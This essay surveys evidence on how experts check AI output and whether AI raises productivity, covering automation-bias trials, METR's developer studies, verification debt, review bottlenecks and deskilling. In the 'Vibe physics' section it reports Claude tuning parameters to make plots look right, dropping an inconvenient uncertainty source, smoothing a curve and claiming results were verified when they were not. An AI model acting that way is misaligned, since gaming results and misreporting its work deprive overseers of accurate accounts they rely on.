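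Part of the reason may be that advice changes how people look. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a later experiment in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When AI wrongly marked an image as clear, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time, so the wrong advice mostly shortened their own check rather than overruling it.

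Both experiments concern software that reads images. For chatbots, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT while working through six invented cases. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who saw the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training alone did not protect them.

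*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to check. This is especially risky for experts who delegate judgement, because they then check less when the work is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Experiments like these may exaggerate the problem, since real assistants are wrong less often than the invented ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial, in ordinary practice, of a chatbot that prepared patients' referrals to specialists. A classifier could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is reassuring about copying, but the notes would also be similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot or already agreed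 with it.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Checking should prevent this, since the person can keep whichever answer is better. The review covers 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

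People working with AI did substantially better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result would fall at about the 41st percentile of what the better one achieved alone.

Combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.46 when the people were better than the AI but a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, a difference the average doesn't show. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

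| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A rough calculation suggests that the people who knew less about the subject were also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. It assumes that people and the AI made their mistakes independently, and that people kept every answer on which both were right. When only one of the two was right, people would have sided with the right one about 86% of the time with the birds but only 60% of the time with the hotel reviews. In those hotel review cases, always accepting the AI's answer would have been right 69% of the time.

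Vaccaro and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. It fits the usual advice, because it means expertise is valuable partly for knowing when to disagree with the AI. It also requires the expert to be better than the AI at the task.

More than 95% of the systems in the review left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work between the AI and the person beforehand, as the advice to delegate routine work recommends. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few results this could be due to chance. For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, the gain was 0.19. This could also be due to chance, but it differed clearly from the loss of 0.27 for decisions.

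#### What later trials changed

The review covers few chatbots and none of today's models, but later trials with physicians mostly confirm the pattern for cases in which the AI is stronger. In both the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues and the dermatology experiment, physicians with an assistant did worse than the assistant alone. As models improve, there are more tasks on which a person who checks the AI's answer lowers its accuracy.

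Trials have also found ways to improve checking. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recent work suggests larger gains when physicians receive training in AI or when the assistant is part of a collaborative routine for reaching a diagnosis.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a different signal. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. About half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, whose colour was based on the average rating of three models from different families.

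Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. They saw both signals at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light is more promising because it marked which cases to examine closely, whereas a general accuracy figure is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

### Errors that only a specialist would see

In *Vibe physics* (2026), published by Anthropic, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes spending two weeks in December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's range, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem that a second-year graduate student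 might receive, and could have solved it alone. Under the rules, Schwartz could give Claude text instructions but could not edit its files.

After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched expectations. Then Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

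One plot needed a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude left out one source because it decided that source made the band too wide, and then smoothed the curve. The result looked just as a physicist would hope. Many of the surveyed researchers relied on inspecting plots, which would not have caught either change.

The most serious error was in the formula that splits the calculation into separate parts, which the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz also missed the error at first. A reader with good mathematics but no background in the subject could have checked every later line and found each one correct. Confirming the error took hours, though the instructions to Claude for correcting it took only two sentences. In the delegation formula, *a* was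 about a minute and *c* was most of a day's work.

Claude's assurances were little use as a check. It reported results as verified without checking them, and wrote documents that justified the paper's formulas with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking until it found nothing new.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught many of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, just as chatbots asked to find literature tend to overlook the same studies. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that a result is correct than it appears, and nobody can tell how much weaker without finding the errors in some other way.

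The tests that worked best were standard ones in the field, such as checking that the new formula reduces to a known result in a simpler case, and each revealed faults. Claude could run such a test in about five minutes, where a student might need two weeks, but it didn't identify which ones to run. The expert mainly contributed knowledge of how this kind of calculation goes wrong.

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken three to five months without AI, so the supervision was well worth the effort. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Some physics results are also easier to check. Anthropic (2026) describes a formula for collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured from cases physicists had worked out by hand. Another version of GPT-5.2 proved it in about 12 hours, and the formula satisfied two relations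 that any correct formula must obey. Those relations don't depend on the model's reasoning, so checking the formula against them could expose an error the model had overlooked.

Eisty and colleagues make the same distinction for code. Running a program, looking at its output and asking the tool to explain itself all rely on evidence from the exchange between the researcher and the AI. A calculation by hand, an earlier program that does the same job or another person's review adds evidence from outside it.

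### Verification debt

Claude's wrong formula caused so much trouble because later results depended on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a result. An unchecked idea that everyone treats as a guess creates no debt until someone uses it to support another claim or decision.

If a paper rests on ten steps and each unchecked step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Checking each step before building on it means correcting one mistake at a time, whereas someone who checks only at the end may find a mistake in step two and have to redo the eight steps after it.

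Checking everything immediately would remove most of the benefit of a fast assistant. Celik and Al-Hashimi instead recommend decision gates at points such as starting an experiment or submitting a paper. Before each gate, a named person either has the outstanding claims checked or explicitly accepts the risk. To know which claims matter, the team keeps a map of its questions, claims, assumptions, sources and tests. The map records who or what produced each item and whether anyone has checked it. An AI agent could maintain the map, but experts would have to confirm its entries.

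The scheme is a proposal, and busy researchers may neglect the work of keeping such a map. Its strength is that it separates a claim's source from how well the claim has held up. An AI's claim that someone has tested may be more reliable than a researcher's guess.

The debt can also build up across a field. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that mathematicians were still studying OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

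### Proofs that a machine checks

Formal proof offers a way to check such work without reading all of it. The author writes the claim and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows. The program rejects a faulty step no matter who wrote the proof or how confident they were. The expert then only has to read the claim.

Such a proof is much stronger than a passing test, which covers only the inputs someone tried. But it establishes only the claim as written, under the stated definitions and assumptions.

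Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that people still have to judge whether the written claim represents the problem they meant to solve. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a function sorts a list, and states the claim as "the output is in increasing order". A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this claim, so the claim also has to include the condition that the output contains the same items as the input. A programmer can quickly see this, but a claim about a clinic's recovery rate would have to specify how to count patients who never came back, which is the judgement the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

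Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose that papers use two scales to report how their authors checked the results. One scale covers the reasoning, and the other covers any computation the results depend on.

| Level | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all the essential steps | None that the result depends on |
| 1 | The authors or collaborators checked all of it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations |
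| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic or a search of every case |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | A certificate that others reproduced or that is part of a formal proof |

The scales are separate because a strong result on one can hide a weak one on the other. Suppose an AI argues that a theorem holds if a million cases hold, and a computer then checks all million exactly. The computation reaches level 2, but if nobody has confirmed that those cases are enough to prove the theorem, the reasoning is at level 0 and the theorem remains unproved. Tian and Narayanan judge the whole result by its weakest essential step.

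The scales were designed for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and some levels have no equivalent in other fields. A climate assessment, for example, could never reach level 3 for reasoning. But readers of almost any paper would benefit from knowing whether an independent expert checked the analysis or the author only ran the code.

### Checking and answering for the result

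An expert may check a result because it could be wrong, or because a named person has to answer for it. As assistants improve, their results need less checking for errors, and a proof assistant, a test or another model can do some of that checking. However good the assistant becomes, a person still has to answer for the result.

Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server arXiv doesn't allow it because a language model cannot take responsibility. Schwartz accepted this reasoning. The acknowledgements credit Claude with all the calculations and state that Schwartz is fully responsible for the paper's content. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also excludes chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy.

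Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023, a Manhattan judge applied this rule when he sanctioned two lawyers over invented citations. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after others had questioned whether they existed.

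The rule is more about whether experts check the output than whether it is right. A lawyer who files an assistant's citations without looking them up has neglected the duty even if every case is real. A scientist who checks a result carefully and still gets it wrong has usually done nothing dishonest, and can correct the paper.

What counts as a reasonable inquiry can change. If assistants become as dependable at some task as a hospital's blood-testing machines, signing without repeating the work may become acceptable for that task too. But people can misjudge how dependable a tool is even when they have good reason to feel sure, as the radiologists did after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

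A signature is also poor evidence that anyone has checked. Tian and Narayanan say that accepting responsibility for a paper does not by itself put its reasoning at level 1. Schwartz points out that graduate students are often co-authors of papers they can't fully understand, and everyone knows the professor is to blame for a mistake. That arrangement works only while the professor has time to read the paper. A manager who signs off 100 AI-written reports a day at five minutes each needs more than eight hours, and five minutes is too short to find a formula that belongs to the wrong system.

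## Whether time saved on tasks raises output

An AI assistant raises output only if it still saves time after checking and the people who handle the work next can keep up. If it lets a team write twice as many reports but their manager can only read as many as before, the company gains little. Experts' own estimates are unreliable even about whether a task got faster.

### METR's 2025 trial

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had contributed for an average of five years to the open-source projects they worked on, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

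Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

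The developers listed the tasks before the random draw, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into three. Counting finished tasks or lines of code would not have given this protection.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
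| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Result of the trial | 19% longer |

The plausible range is 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

This difference between believed and measured savings is the perception gap. The developers' forecasts tracked the real times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so the gap didn't come from a general inability to judge how long work takes. But they never did the same task with and without AI, so they had nothing to show them what AI had changed.

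An expert who wants to know how much AI speeds up their own work could toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, and record how long the task takes. They would need many tasks, since 246 were only just enough to tell a 19% slowdown from no effect.

#### Why the developers were slower

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reading AI output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reading and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

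Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked context that the developers had never written down.

Most of these fit the delegation condition. Someone who knows a project well can do the task quickly alone, the task is slow to explain when its context isn't written down, and unreliable output often fails the check. The developers kept delegating anyway because they were optimistic.

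The evidence was mixed or unclear for nine other possible causes and counted against six more, including cheating and an unfamiliar editor. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small to establish any single cause.

One participant is the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser. They did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. They expected to spend half an hour finding out why some tests ran slowly, but with AI it took more than four hours. When the agent wrote new tests, it didn't follow the conventions of neighbouring files, so the participant had to keep checking its work and refining the prompt. One model kept adding a constant that the web standard doesn't contain.

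The participant also misjudged tasks done without AI, and two bad estimates are weak evidence. The participant's description of how the work felt is more informative. They made a game of getting the agent to do everything and enjoyed that more than writing similar code over and over, but they didn't think it was faster. People may mistake more pleasant work for faster work.

### The follow-up with newer tools

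METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe why they no longer trust the trial's design in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
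|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both ranges in the follow-up include zero, so the trial doesn't show that AI saved any time. But METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers kept many of the most suitable tasks out of the trial.

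Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. One developer who did take part completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

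Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two with an agent. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of a trial, the trial will show no time saved.

The 64% could be too high in another sense. Without AI, the developer might never have started the two long tasks, since they may not be worth 40 hours of work. In that case, AI made two extra pieces of work possible in four hours rather than saving 36 hours.

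Some developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. A trial that compares times per task will miss part of what these developers gain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports the idea that the choice of tasks matters. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all the follow-up's tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and the gain may have been larger still on the tasks they withheld.

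The first trial's slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Models have improved again since then, and as they improve, the experiment gets harder to repeat because fewer developers will agree to do half their work without AI.

### Perceived savings in 2026

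Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics or PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be sincere. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The speed-up is large because building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project.

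Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the perception gap, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may do different work or be overcorrecting. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR concluded that the two whose public work it could check had both overstated their gains. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

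Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated an average speed-up of 1.9 times, and their estimates have the same weakness. They may be right, but their confidence isn't evidence that they are, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

People also notice some losses of time more readily than others. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed engineers about how they had lost time when using coding agents. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking, which sometimes took longer than the agent had saved. The survey's question about hours saved covered only the engineer's own tool, not time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. An engineer could therefore truthfully report saving two hours even if a colleague spent two hours reviewing the resulting change.

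Liking a tool is no better as evidence that it raises output. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a controlled study, found that coding agents made programmers more accurate on a first task. When the programmers then had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used one were no more accurate than the others, though they preferred working with the agent. Time saved on the first version can be lost if someone later has to change the code by hand.

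### Why earlier experiments found gains

Before METR's first trial, most experiments had found that AI sped developers up. The largest were three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The companies gave a random selection of their 4,867 developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

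Becker and colleagues describe a smaller experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server in JavaScript. The model's training data must have included many such servers.

Three differences probably explain most of the disagreement with METR's first trial. First, the developers in that trial knew their code very well, while many company developers, especially the less experienced, had more to gain from a suggestion. Second, writing a web server from scratch doesn't require knowing the conventions of a ten-year-old project. Third, the company developers' tool completed lines of code, which they could quickly accept or ignore, while an agent's longer output took more time to read and correct.

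METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, while the company trials counted the tasks developers finished. AI could raise that count by encouraging developers to divide their work into smaller pieces.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) supports the explanation based on familiar code. At the software company it covers, developers who started using AI proposed about 44% more code changes in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

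The team that builds OpenAI's Codex has nearly ideal conditions for AI to raise output, with a young project and the latest agents. Epoch AI estimated that the share of contributors' working days with output worth at least 12 hours of engineering effort rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch doesn't treat this as proof that AI caused the rise, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken those engineers without AI.

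### From faster tasks to a shorter week

Even a large speed-up on some tasks has a limited effect on the whole week. If an assistant makes tasks that fill a share *s* of the week *k* times as fast, and adds checking that takes a share *v*, the share of the week it saves is

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*) − *v*

If a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that an assistant can do in half the time, the assistant saves eight hours, or 20% of the week. If checking the results takes three hours, the saving falls to five hours, or 12.5%. Spending those five hours on the same mix of work would raise output by about 14%, since the researcher now does in 35 hours what used to take 40.

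Suppose an assistant can do 16 of a researcher's 40 hours of work. Even if it did that part instantly and perfectly, the other 24 hours would still be needed, so output could rise by at most 67% unless the researcher could hand over some of the remaining work too.

The benefit also depends on how people use the hours they save. If the researcher spends all five on tasks that are now quick, such as drafting more analyses, there will be many more drafts but no more time to decide which are worth publishing.

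Checking AI output can take a lot of time. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, who said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours didn't already account for this, the real saving was under five hours. About 75% of the workers said they had become more productive, but only 13% of organisations had seen significant business gains. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, sponsors the institute behind the survey, though it has little interest in drawing attention to the six hours spent on checking and corrections.

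### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project has accepted). He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, but nobody can tell how many of the fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced.

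It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes among their coworkers in the same months. By this measure, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or for other reasons. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

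Developers' output rose only about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of that difference may arise because developers who write a lot of code also use more AI.

The company had many new projects and put no limit on spending, so gains at most companies should be smaller. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

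### Review as the bottleneck

The company's developers wrote much more code, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. Much of the checking moved to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
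| A review with a comment that a person wrote | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to about 21%, but people are reviewing more than before. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now has 310. People commented on 39 of the original 100 and now comment on about 65 of the 310, so the number that nobody comments on has risen from 61 to about 245.

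He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a fix within two weeks. These results are reassuring about obvious faults, but neither measure would detect an undiscovered security flaw or working code that will be hard to change in two years.

AI reviewers may also be good enough to replace many human ones, but the company can't know which faults they miss unless people read at least a sample of the changes.

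#### Evidence from other projects

It is less clear whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about half in early 2024 and has since fallen below 30%.

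*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents. Agents may therefore not be the reason in any particular project. Developers in projects with agents also tested somewhat more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes. The longer descriptions could make reviewing easier or just give reviewers more to read.

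Reviewers with too much to read can also take longer instead of reading less, which protects quality but delays the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied data on 700,000 workers at 718 firms. They found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

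The firms' engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests after agents arrived. The number of tasks the firms completed and put into use rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would make a simple count misleading.

This result may differ from the doubling of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied because Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks, and averaged over firms where many engineers may hardly have used the agents. Their data also end in March 2026, before the most recent models.

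### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains from AI tools through every stage of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the total effect of using all three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

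| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions a project publishes for people to use, rose by 30%. Lines of code rose most, partly because they are the easiest thing for an agent to produce, and they are the weakest measure of the code's value.

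Developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, and a matched comparison can't fully remove this bias. The researchers tried to detect it by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also found no difference in the two groups' trends before adoption. Any remaining bias would probably affect the size of the effects more than the steep fall from one stage to the next.

#### The weak-link explanation

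Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to the "weak link" in production, the stage where people still work at their old speed. How much a weak link holds back the rest depends on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, one input can't replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI-produced work and the human effort that follows it, so neither can easily replace the other.

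A simplified version with one stage shows what this implies. Let *U* be the amount of code that arrives from the earlier stage and *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

*Y* = 1 / ∛(½/*U*³ + ½/*H*³)

When code and human effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises output to just under 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it beyond that. Doubling both code and human effort would double output.

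The limit in the model may not be permanent. An agent that reviews code reliably or prepares releases would ease the later stages too, and the researchers expect future gains to depend on this. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

#### New apps and their users

A software release has little value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's store. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users.

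The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations. They also exclude software that companies make for their own staff, such as a tool that saves ten colleagues an hour a week. Such software could account for much of the benefit. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, engineers used agents for prototypes and experiments in 23% of cases and for internal tools in 20%.

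### Research output

In Google's survey of more than 600 scientists, Codreanu and colleagues found that respondents believed AI saved them just under seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week, and mostly put that time back into research. No trial has checked the figure against a control group, so respondents may have overestimated the time saved.

The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time verifying AI output. AI speeds up computational work more than laboratory work, so the delay moves to experiments.

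Researchers in a hypothetical laboratory think of ten plausible hypotheses a month but have the equipment to test only four. If AI helps them think of 15, they still test four, and their backlog grows by 11 a month instead of six. The extra ideas are useful only if the researchers can pick out better ones to test, which is the kind of judgement that takes longest to check. Some scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions, so having more ideas doesn't necessarily lead researchers to test bolder ones.

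Testing ideas should hold up research less in fields that work mainly with existing data, because an agent can run the tests as well as suggest them. Anthropic examined this in its trial with social scientists. After six months, the researchers given Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but the number of papers they submitted or posted had not risen.

Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents before the trial did produce more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work higher. But early adopters may already have been more productive, so the random comparison is better evidence of the effect of access to an agent. Its weakness is the short follow-up. A social science paper often takes much longer than six months to go from first data to publication in a journal, so some of the additional projects may still become papers.

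## What delegation does to expertise

Faster work is of little use if nobody can check it, and experts check AI output using knowledge they mostly gained before they had an assistant. A common objection to delegating routine tasks is that people learn judgement by doing them and keep it by continuing to do them. Cline (2026) makes this argument about legal training in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*. Law schools teach doctrine, but a junior lawyer learns to judge a case by drafting memos that a senior lawyer marks up and returns for revision. A junior who asks an assistant for the draft may hand in a better memo but learn less from the corrections.

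The objection combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Practised experts lose skills they stop using, which is called deskilling.
- Beginners who delegate never acquire the skills.
- Assistants let people take on work that they could never judge.

An expert who has lost a skill can practise it again, but a beginner who never had it may not know what is missing.

### Whether practised experts lose skill

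The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video. Researchers have measured how well experienced doctors work once this software is switched off, though it is not an AI assistant in the sense used here.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000. Zhou (2025) reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

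| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in about 145. The detection rate plausibly fell by between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, showed no fall, though there were few of them.

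Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the rate. Zhou's more serious criticisms are that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, or explain clearly how patients came to be in the later group. Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

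Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team suggests that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other patients, so any loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the software, may never have come to rely on it.

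The second study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years at one centre. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' unaided detection didn't fall, and those who were already good at it improved. Okumura's team included developers of the software.

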